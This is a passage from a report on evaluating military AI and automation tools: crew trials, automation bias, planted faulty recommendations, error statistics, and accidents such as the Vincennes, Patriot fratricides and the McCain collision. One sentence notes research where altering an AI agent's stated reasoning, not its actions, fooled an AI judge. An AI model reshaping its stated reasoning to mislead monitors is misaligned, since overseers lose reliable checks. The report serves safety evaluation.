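This cancels out a general benefit from practice, but not everything that carries over from one run to the next. A crew might learn an option from the tool and then use it in the unaided run, which would make the tool seem less useful than it was. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* describes an earlier submarine simulation by Chen and colleagues in which lines on the display helped people judge how close another vessel would come, but not always. The results differed depending on whether the same people worked both with and without the lines. People who had the lines also did worse on a standard test of situation awareness. As a check, the analysts can compare only the first runs, where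 no crew has yet worked under the other condition.

### Familiar, novel and difficult scenarios

The test should include familiar scenarios, to check whether the tool makes routine work worse, and novel ones, to check how crews cope when they use the tool in situations its developers never saw. Someone outside the development team should write the novel scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

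Scenarios work well in pairs that begin the same way. For example, an aircraft might leave its route and descend towards a ship without answering the radio. It attacks in the first scenario, but in the second it is an airliner with an electrical fault. A crew that fires early would do well in the first and very badly in the second, so testers can use the pair to distinguish better judgement from greater readiness to shoot.

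The trial needs both easy and hard problems, because it is difficult to predict which kind will make people rely more on the tool. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship past another with advice from a computer aid. They followed the aid on 81% of the easiest problems and 64% of the hardest, where it was wrong more often. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, by contrast, reports that people relied on automation more when the task was difficult. The students received feedback after each problem, so perhaps they followed the aid less on the hard ones because they could see its mistakes.

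### Planting faulty recommendations

Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when the tool is very good and when the crew has stopped checking. To tell these cases apart, testers can plant recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the crew rejects.

The faults planted in the tool's recommendations should resemble its real ones, such as recommending an infrared weapon for a target under cloud. Crews should know, as they would in service, that the tool can be wrong, but not when. Before the run, independent experts should record which recommendations are faulty and why. The analysts should also count the sound recommendations that crews reject, because a crew could catch every fault by rejecting every recommendation.

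The experiments below measured how often people followed wrong advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 72 students | Steering past another ship | 68% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 56 students | Steering past another ship | 57% |
| *What is Human in Judgment* | 236 West Point cadets | Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones | 8% |
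| *What is Human in Judgment* | 702 young civilians | Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones | 18% |

The students in the first ship experiment barely told good advice from bad, since they followed 72% of the correct turns the aid recommended and 68% of the wrong ones. In an earlier version of the task they had followed 85% of the wrong ones. Telling them that the aid took the rules for avoiding collisions into account may have caused part of the improvement. In the second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence in its advice made no significant difference. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) also found no benefit from confidence scores, although information about the automation's reasoning did help.

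The cadets had an easier job. They identified aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The table covers only the easier pictures, where they could check the AI's advice against a guide. The 8% is an estimate adjusted for differences between the cadets and the civilians, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 12%. *What is Human in Judgment* also gives a lower figure of 3.9%, but that is a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake.

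The 8% figure is probably optimistic for a real tool, because an operator who sees the recommendation first has no answer of their own to defend. The civilians are also a weak comparison, because they got only 52% of the practice pictures right, about the same as guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which someone misses a threat because the software gave no warning.

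Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion: they reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44% of trials, although some may have been confident in their own answers. The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested a replica of an AI targeting system. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says that participants approved strikes more readily if an intelligence officer, not the AI system, had supplied the information, and that more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

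That result counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But comparing approval rates doesn't show whether people approved the right strikes. Soldiers could trust software less than an intelligence officer and still trust both too much. Testing whether they do requires recommendations with a known right answer.

Catching errors is also only a stand-in for avoiding harm. In the second ship experiment, students who followed "wrong" advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The researchers scored each turn on efficiency and the rules of navigation as well as distance, so the "wrong" turn was not always the more dangerous one. An approver should ask that the planted faults be ones that would hurt someone.

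It is hard to decide how many faults to plant. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment*, found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the real tool is wrong 3% of the time and the trial plants faults in 30% of cases, crews will probably become warier than they would be in service. But at 3%, it takes about a thousand recommendations to produce 30 faults. One compromise is to give each crew a long stretch of sound recommendations followed by a single serious fault. If half of 40 crews caught it, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would run from about 35% to 65%.

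### Whether involving users reduces automation bias

Helping to design a tool could teach crews its weaknesses and lead them to check it more carefully, but it could just as easily make them trust it more than they should. None of the experiments above compared people who had helped with the design with people who hadn't, so they don't show which effect is more likely.

Users may not raise the problem of automation bias themselves. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 soldiers who operate the Patriot air-defence missile system, train its crews or evaluate them. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how badly each could affect a mission, with 8 as the most serious. An incomplete understanding of the system came first, with an average score of 6.9, and automation bias came seventh, with 3.0. Specialists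 who knew the system best seemed more worried about automation bias, although the groups were too small to be sure. A design team that worked only from the users' priorities might therefore give automation bias little attention.

The vehicle experiment also shows that trust can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. Gegoff and colleagues tested two displays, which they had designed in consultation with Australian defence experts. Students rated their trust in the more detailed display at 2.57 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for the other, but did not choose significantly better vehicles with it. They did decide faster, so they may have trusted it more partly because it was easier to use. Trust ratings are also only a rough guide to behaviour. In the first ship experiment, the correlation between students' trust in the aid and how often they followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about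 a fifth of the variation.

An Air Force sprint could directly test whether helping to develop the tool affects how well crews catch faults. The organisers would randomly choose which available crews work with the developers, then give all the crews the same training and planted faults. If the crews that worked with the developers caught fewer faults, the approver would know that their enthusiasm is weak evidence of safety.

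### Runs in which the tool fails

A crew also has to cope when the tool stops working. The trial should include a sudden shutdown during a battle and a failure that is harder to notice, such as a data feed that freezes while the tool keeps making recommendations from old positions. Analysts can measure how long the crew takes to notice the failure, how long it takes to account for every aircraft again, and what harm occurs in the meantime. They should compare the results with those of crews who never had the tool, since some of the harm might have happened anyway.

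People who leave more of the work to automation may recover more slowly when it fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports on a simulated air traffic task in which participants had to step in when the automation failed to prevent a conflict between aircraft. Participants whose automation normally did less of the work resolved the conflicts faster. A tool that performs better when it works normally could therefore be the worse choice if it fails often enough.

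Separate runs should test gradual failures. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes laboratory software that lets researchers make automation steadily less reliable during a session. The same method would show how much worse a command tool has to get before a crew stops relying on it.

### How many errors get through

The share of decisions in which a faulty recommendation gets past the crew depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the crew notices. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are faulty and *c* is the share of faulty ones that the crew catches:

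errors that get through = e × (1 − c)

With half the faults caught, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time and one that is wrong 3% of the time compare as follows:

0.30 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, or 15 in every 100 decisions

0.03 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.015, or 1.5 in every 100 decisions

The calculation assumes that the crew considers one recommendation per decision and replaces each faulty one it catches with a sound plan. It also assumes that crews check both tools equally well, which is doubtful.

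A more serious problem is that some errors do more harm than others. Developers may fix the common, minor errors first and leave the rare ones that would send a missile towards a friendly aircraft. A tool that makes a tenth as many errors is no safer if those errors do ten times as much harm on average.

The approver also can't take *c* from published experiments, because the results vary too much. The cadets rejected about 92% of wrong advice, and the students in the first ship experiment rejected about 32%. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time, about 0.25 errors per 100 decisions would get through at the first rate and about 2 at the second, an eightfold difference.

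### What a clean record proves

Suppose crews complete 40 runs with the tool and never attack a friendly or civilian aircraft. The true chance of such an attack could still be well above zero. If the chance in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. For small values of *p*, this gives a simple rule:

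upper limit ≈ 3 / n

For 40 runs the limit is 3/40, or 7.5%, so crews that make no wrongful attacks in 40 runs could still have a true rate of one in every 13 or 14 runs. To support a claim of no more than one in 1,000, the crews would need 3,000 runs without a wrongful attack. At four runs a day in one simulator, that would take 750 days, and the developers would probably have changed the tool long before then.

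The runs also have to be independent. If ten crews do four runs each, a crew that misunderstands the tool may make the same mistake in all four. If each crew behaved the same way in all four of its runs, there would effectively be only ten trials, and the rule would give 30% (an exact calculation gives 26%). Runs in which the crew had no opportunity to attack the wrong aircraft shouldn't count.

Showing that the tool is safer requires comparing runs with and without it, which takes even more data when harm is rare. If crews attacked a wrong aircraft in 10% of runs without the tool and 5% with it, a trial would need roughly 430 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

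Developers can test the software on thousands of cases without a crew to estimate how often it is wrong, and use crews only to measure how many of its errors they catch. The cases still have to resemble real operations, and someone has to know the right answers. Using another AI model to mark the software's answers is risky. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an AI agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false positives by up to 90%.

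### What official rules ask for

Official rules support much of this testing but leave most of the details to the approver. Each requirement below is listed with the date of its source document, and an approver should check for later editions.

US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from January 2023. *What is Human in Judgment* still cited it in May 2026 as US policy on human oversight of force. The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do. It covers weapon systems, so a tool that only suggests plans may fall outside it. A 2022 instruction on human systems integration covers human factors and training in defence purchases more generally. The design standard MIL-STD-1472 sets detailed criteria for displays and controls, but a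 display that meets them can still present bad advice.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. It puts into practice earlier principles that require the relevant people to understand an AI system and its outputs, and the system to be demonstrably reliable. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. The need to be able to switch a system off is a good reason to include test runs in which the tool fails.

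The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses automation bias more directly. *What is Human in Judgment* quotes it as saying that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of that bias. A state can easily document this training without showing that it worked. None of these requirements specifies how many planted faults a crew must catch, so the approver has to set that number and justify it.

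### Tools that change after the test

These tests assume that the tool will behave in service as it did in the trial. That is reasonable for software with fixed rules, but much less so for AI agents that choose their own sources, remember earlier work and pass tasks to other agents. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

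Richard and colleagues examined whether established methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents, interviewed a dozen experts, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices. For example, testers assume that they can specify a system's inputs beforehand, that repeated trials are independent, and that results stay valid until somebody declares a change. The researchers conclude that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

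One of their examples is an agent that maintains a picture of ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside what the sensors detected, and the officer who takes over can't tell which is which. The agent's behaviour may change as this memory grows, but its software stays the same, so nothing triggers a new test. The rule of three divided by *n* is also unreliable here, because runs that share a memory aren't independent. Testers could clear the memory before each run, but then they would be testing a different system from the one that crews will use after a month.

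The researchers inferred these problems from how agents work and didn't run any tests. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solutions. They also didn't assess whether people can supervise agents, because that requires experiments with human subjects. Their results therefore can't replace crew trials.

The researchers think testers can support narrower claims. An approver might accept evidence that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that software checks its most consequential actions against fixed rules, and that its answers vary only within measured limits when it repeats the same task. For changes that no test can anticipate, they recommend monitoring the agent in service, setting conditions under which the evidence expires, and naming an owner for the remaining risk. For a battle management tool, the approval could lapse after six months, or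 as soon as the tool gains a new data source or starts sharing its memory with another agent. Crews would then have to repeat the runs with planted faults before using it again.

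## What accidents and combat use show

Studying a crew can prevent an accident only if the study finds the fault and somebody fixes it. Official investigations of three accidents give enough detail to judge whether a study was likely to have led to a fix. In each case, automation had changed the crew's tasks or how they got their information, though none of the equipment was AI in the modern sense.

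### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the captain decided to fire, and two missiles brought the airliner down. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gives the death toll as 290.

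*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the crew's statements with data from the ship's computers. The statements and the data conflicted on several of the most important facts.

| | What crew members reported | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An Iranian F-14, because of a military identification code | A civilian code only |
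| Height | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising, to about 12,950 feet at launch |
| Speed | Increasing, to about 445 knots | About 385 knots at launch |
| Route | Away from the centre line that airliners usually followed | 3.37 nautical miles off the centre line, but inside the airway |

An awkward feature of the equipment probably caused the false code. An operator kept the airliner selected on his screen for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted identification signals stayed over the airfield, because he had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code.

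The error about height is harder to explain. The captain's large screens could not display height, so he would have had to read it from a smaller display, which he normally left to operators he thought were better at it. A petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Navy doctors suggested that the petty officer was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that he mixed up the figures for range and height. A better display would help if an operator confuses two figures, but perhaps not if his expectations distort how he reads them.

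The way the captain had organised the crew weakened the checks on these reports. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given him several jobs, including talking on the radio. An inexperienced officer took over the vacant post. The petty officer thought this man was weak and began to act as a leader. The experienced officer then passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. Navigation teams catch many errors because colleagues overhear one another, but on the Vincennes overhearing may have spread an error. Three others backed up the petty officer, and investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently.

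Fogarty judged that the crew's training was adequate, but he recommended exercises with simulated airliners flying close to hostile aircraft. He found that the captain had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed him to fire first, and recommended no change to them. He did want clearer radio warnings, because pilots couldn't easily tell from the existing ones which aircraft the ship was calling.

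The investigators disagreed about how much each factor mattered. Fogarty thought time pressure had played a significant role and stress may have played a major one. He concluded that the ship's combat system had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if it had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive and placed the main responsibility on Iran. He noted that the crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way even without the F-14 label.

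Even so, Crowe asked for more work on fitting the displays to their users, and the Navy then began its research programme on decisions under stress. A developer who had watched this crew in an exercise might well have noticed that the captain's main screens did not show height and that the operator had to move the identification area by hand. Fixing both would probably have prevented the false code and made the false descent easier to catch. But a developer watching an exercise without airliners might not have realised how dangerous these faults were, and Crowe may be right that the captain would have fired anyway.

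The case also shows the limits of interviewing people after an incident. One crew member remembered the height as 7,800 feet and told investigators that he couldn't get it out of his mind. Fogarty established that another man's figure was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the recordings, a careful interviewer might have produced a confident, detailed account that was wrong.

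### Patriot units, 2003

The Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortfalls. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot units, AWACS aircraft and Navy ships shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot system's displays, software and operating rules did not fit the war well. They relied largely on automation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, but crews faced only nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by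 friendly aircraft. The board did not say how much each shortfall contributed, and noted that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put more weight on decisions that developers and commanders had made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who operate them.) Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators either didn't hear about it or did little in response. Training consisted largely of drills, the Army put inexperienced people in key posts, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

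An officer who represented Patriot's users asked how twenty years of MANPRINT work had missed all this. Hawley, who worked for the Army Research Laboratory, went back through the old assessments to find out. The assessors had checked controls and displays and asked panels of experts for their opinions. These methods were reasonable for the original system, which operators controlled largely by hand. As the software took over more of the work, operators became its supervisors, but the assessors kept asking much the same questions. Users who didn't understand the new functions couldn't tell the assessors what was missing. When problems did appear in tests, people often put them off as training issues and mostly never dealt with them.

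The Patriot accidents are therefore a serious objection to the idea that involving users makes a tool safe. A different kind of study might have helped, such as one of what a supervisor could check in ten seconds with friendly aircraft all around. But the Army already knew about the worst technical faults, so further observation would have prevented the accidents only if it had led somebody to act.

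Hawley's account draws on documents, interviews and observation of crews. It gives a broad explanation and does not reconstruct each operator's actions, but later events support it. When the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults from Iraq, friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" and many of the same human problems had returned. Hawley's team came under enormous pressure to approve the software anyway, with a promise that it would be fixed later.

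### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica.

The destroyer had touch screens for steering and speed. The captain distrusted the system after months of false alarms and often ran it in a backup mode, which gave him more direct control. Just before the collision, he saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over speed control.

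Steering moved to the second sailor's station by mistake. In normal mode both sailors had to confirm a transfer, but in backup mode one station could take control alone. Each screen showed which station was in control, but only in a small box of green text. Neither sailor realised what had happened, and the helmsman called out that he had lost steering.

A second mistake happened while sailors were transferring control of the speed. The controls for the two propeller shafts became unlinked, so when the second sailor slowed the ship, only the left shaft slowed. The right shaft kept turning at nearly the old speed and pushed the ship left, into the tanker's path.

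Training and procedures were poor as well. The chief petty officer who trained sailors on the system had received less than an hour of instruction himself. The NTSB found that the written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, according to findings reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The captain had also rejected advice to put extra crew on watch, because he wanted them to sleep another hour.

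The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the backup mode, the crew's loss of awareness and their failure to follow emergency procedures as contributing factors, and separately found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely. The Navy gave more weight to the people on board. A spokesman told Miller and colleagues that there was no single cause, and cited human error made worse by complacency and overconfidence. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also lists fatigue as a factor.

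Observation would have been more likely to prevent this accident than the other two. Three captains, including the McCain's, had agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Technicians sometimes disabled the touch screens to prevent accidental taps. One component failed if it tracked more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some before they reached that number. Yet the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no reports about this system until after the collision. A developer who relied on that database would have thought the system was working, but would probably have seen these problems after spending a week on a few ships' bridges. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, human-factors specialists had only a limited part in reviewing the design.

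After the accident, the Navy surveyed the fleet, and sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) describes a plan to put physical throttles on every destroyer with the touch-screen system, starting in 2020. An admiral said no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of influence over it.

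Here the users' preferences fit what went wrong, though such preferences are often a poor guide. Task & Purpose quotes the NTSB as saying that physical throttles give immediate feedback by touch and make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed. That feedback might well have exposed the mistake that turned the ship, but throttles alone would not have stopped steering control from moving to the wrong station.

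### An AI tool in the Iran campaign

Accidents show where a system failed, but finding out how often it helped requires measuring its benefits in service. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee that an AI tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days.

*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes a tool that passes intelligence to aircrews and to the operators of large attack drones. Much of the information about Iranian threats was Top Secret, and people took 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a crew. The AI tool converts the relevant data to the lower Secret level and delivers it to the cockpit in two or three seconds. Conley said a small team of the command's own specialists built it on the first day of the campaign, when they realised their aircraft were at risk.

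The tool therefore came from people close to the operation who were responding to a problem they could see. Conley did not say whether they had watched aircrews or asked them what they needed. The tool does a narrower job than the tools in the Air Force sprints, because it delivers information and leaves the crew to decide what to do.

The time saved is easy to believe and could matter a great deal. An aircraft flying at 240 miles an hour covers 100 miles in 25 minutes, so a warning that takes that long may arrive after the aircraft has passed the threat. By Conley's figures, the tool is 400 to 900 times faster:

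slowest tool time, fastest manual time: 20 × 60 / 3 = 400

fastest tool time, slowest manual time: 30 × 60 / 2 = 900

The number of aircraft saved is much harder to establish. Conley said the command had data but gave no figures, and Seck mentions no independent check. Counting a rescue means judging what would have happened without the warning. Suppose 500 warnings led crews to change their route. The tool saved five aircraft if one in 100 would otherwise have been shot down, and 50 if one in ten would have been, but the flight records would look the same either way.

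Some of the speed also came from having people supervise the work instead of doing each step, a role Conley described as "on the loop". People who used to check each message might have caught a missing detail or a threat marked in the wrong place. The command would need to count wrong and missing warnings, including any that sent an aircraft towards danger, to know whether crews are safer overall. Conley gave no such count.

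### Why evidence from operations is weak

The most basic difficulty is the small number of events. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in Iraq, and two of them were friendly aircraft. That is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. Even if the true rate stayed at two in 11, the Army would have about an 11% chance of firing on no friendly aircraft in its next 11 engagements, so a clean record would be fairly weak evidence that its changes had worked.

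The rate of wrongful attacks also depends on whether it is calculated per engagement or per friendly flight. Two wrongful attacks are 18% of engagements but only about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. The first figure suggests that the system is dangerous when it fires, and the second suggests that it rarely harms anybody. Both are correct, so comparisons between systems or wars must use the same measure. Even then, a war with more friendly aircraft near the missile batteries would offer more chances for a mistake.

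Accidents and combat incidents rarely have a comparison group. The Vincennes case has something close to one, because the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner. The frigate's captain judged that the airliner was not a threat, partly because of how far away it would pass and partly because of past experience. But the airliner was not heading for his ship, and he was not managing the fight with the gunboats, so his correct decision doesn't show that his crew was better organised or had better displays.

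After an accident, the services usually change several things at once. The Navy issued new instructions for the destroyers' navigation system, improved training and planned new throttles. The Army developed new Patriot software and tested a new kind of command post with it. This makes sense when lives are at stake, but if accidents become rarer, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A developer could find out by introducing the changes in a random order across ships or units. The Navy expected to take seven years to refit 32 destroyers, which is long enough for such a comparison. Collisions would still be too rare to compare, so near misses and steering errors would be more useful measures.

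Much of the evidence is also secret. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report, and the public version of Fogarty's investigation has passages removed. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, reviewed military AI systems and had to infer the likely uses of some from what is known about military needs. They also warn that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a major supplier, without scrutiny. Outsiders seldom have the data to check a published claim of success, and the people who do are often responsible for the tool.

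Even an honest official may get the first account wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements about the Vincennes with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing and inside the corridor. Investigators could correct him because the ship had recorded the data. Claims about an AI tool need similar records of what the tool recommended, what the crew saw and what they did.

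Because investigations begin with a disaster, they also provide little evidence of how often the same practice worked. The officer on the Vincennes trusted colleagues who had been reliable before, and a captain in a fight can't check every report himself. To learn whether such trust is generally a mistake, researchers would have to study ordinary watches too, including those in which a colleague's quick report saved the ship.

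### Skills and tools that drift

A tool that suits its crew at first may not suit them ten years later if their mission has changed. According to Fogarty, the Navy's methods for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean. In the Gulf, airliners made more than 1,000 flights a week, and an aircraft could reach a ship within minutes of taking off. A study of crews in the Atlantic might have produced a design that worked well there but missed the problem in the Gulf.

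Patriot crews lost skills as their work narrowed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on officers who had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. The briefing says that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them "have atrophied". The Army had good reason to concentrate on missiles, the main threat, but the officers still needed their aircraft-tracking skills whenever the software mistook an aircraft for a missile.

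Automation makes this loss of skill hard to see, because the crew does well as long as the software is right. Hawley points out that Patriot crews believed they were ready for combat because they did well in the Army's test drills. Telling crews to watch the automation more closely would not have restored their skill. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios, and these two changes depend on each other. An operator who has more control but no practice at identifying aircraft may replace the software's mistakes with their own, and may also be too slow to stop a real missile.

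This suggests practicing regularly on problems the tool gets wrong, and sometimes without the tool. If people at the special operations command stop preparing intelligence for aircrews by hand, they may not be able to do it in 20 or 30 minutes when the software fails. They could keep the skill by sending a few messages the old way each week, in an exercise where the delay puts no aircraft at risk.

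Crews also change how they use a tool. The McCain's captain routinely used the backup mode, which removed a safeguard he didn't know about. The manufacturer kept improving the system, so controls differed from ship to ship, and the manual on board was three years out of date. Two sailors on the bridge that night had come from a cruiser without the system. A developer who had watched the first crew to use the system would have known little about how the McCain's crew worked.

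Developers therefore need to watch crews again. Good times to do this are after a major software update, when a unit takes on a new mission, and when the people who trained with the original developers have left. Developers should look for functions that crews have switched off and tasks that only one person still knows how to do. They should also ask newcomers to explain what the tool is doing, since experienced users may have learned to work around a fault without mentioning it.

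Going back is of little use if nobody has to act on the findings. Hawley reports that under the Army's procedures in 2007, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix any equipment fault found in testing, and an independent evaluator followed its progress. If the fault was in training, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but could not require a plan. Many of the problems that observers find in a mature tool are training faults. Before fielding a tool, its buyers should therefore name someone with the authority and budget to change the training and procedures as well as the software.
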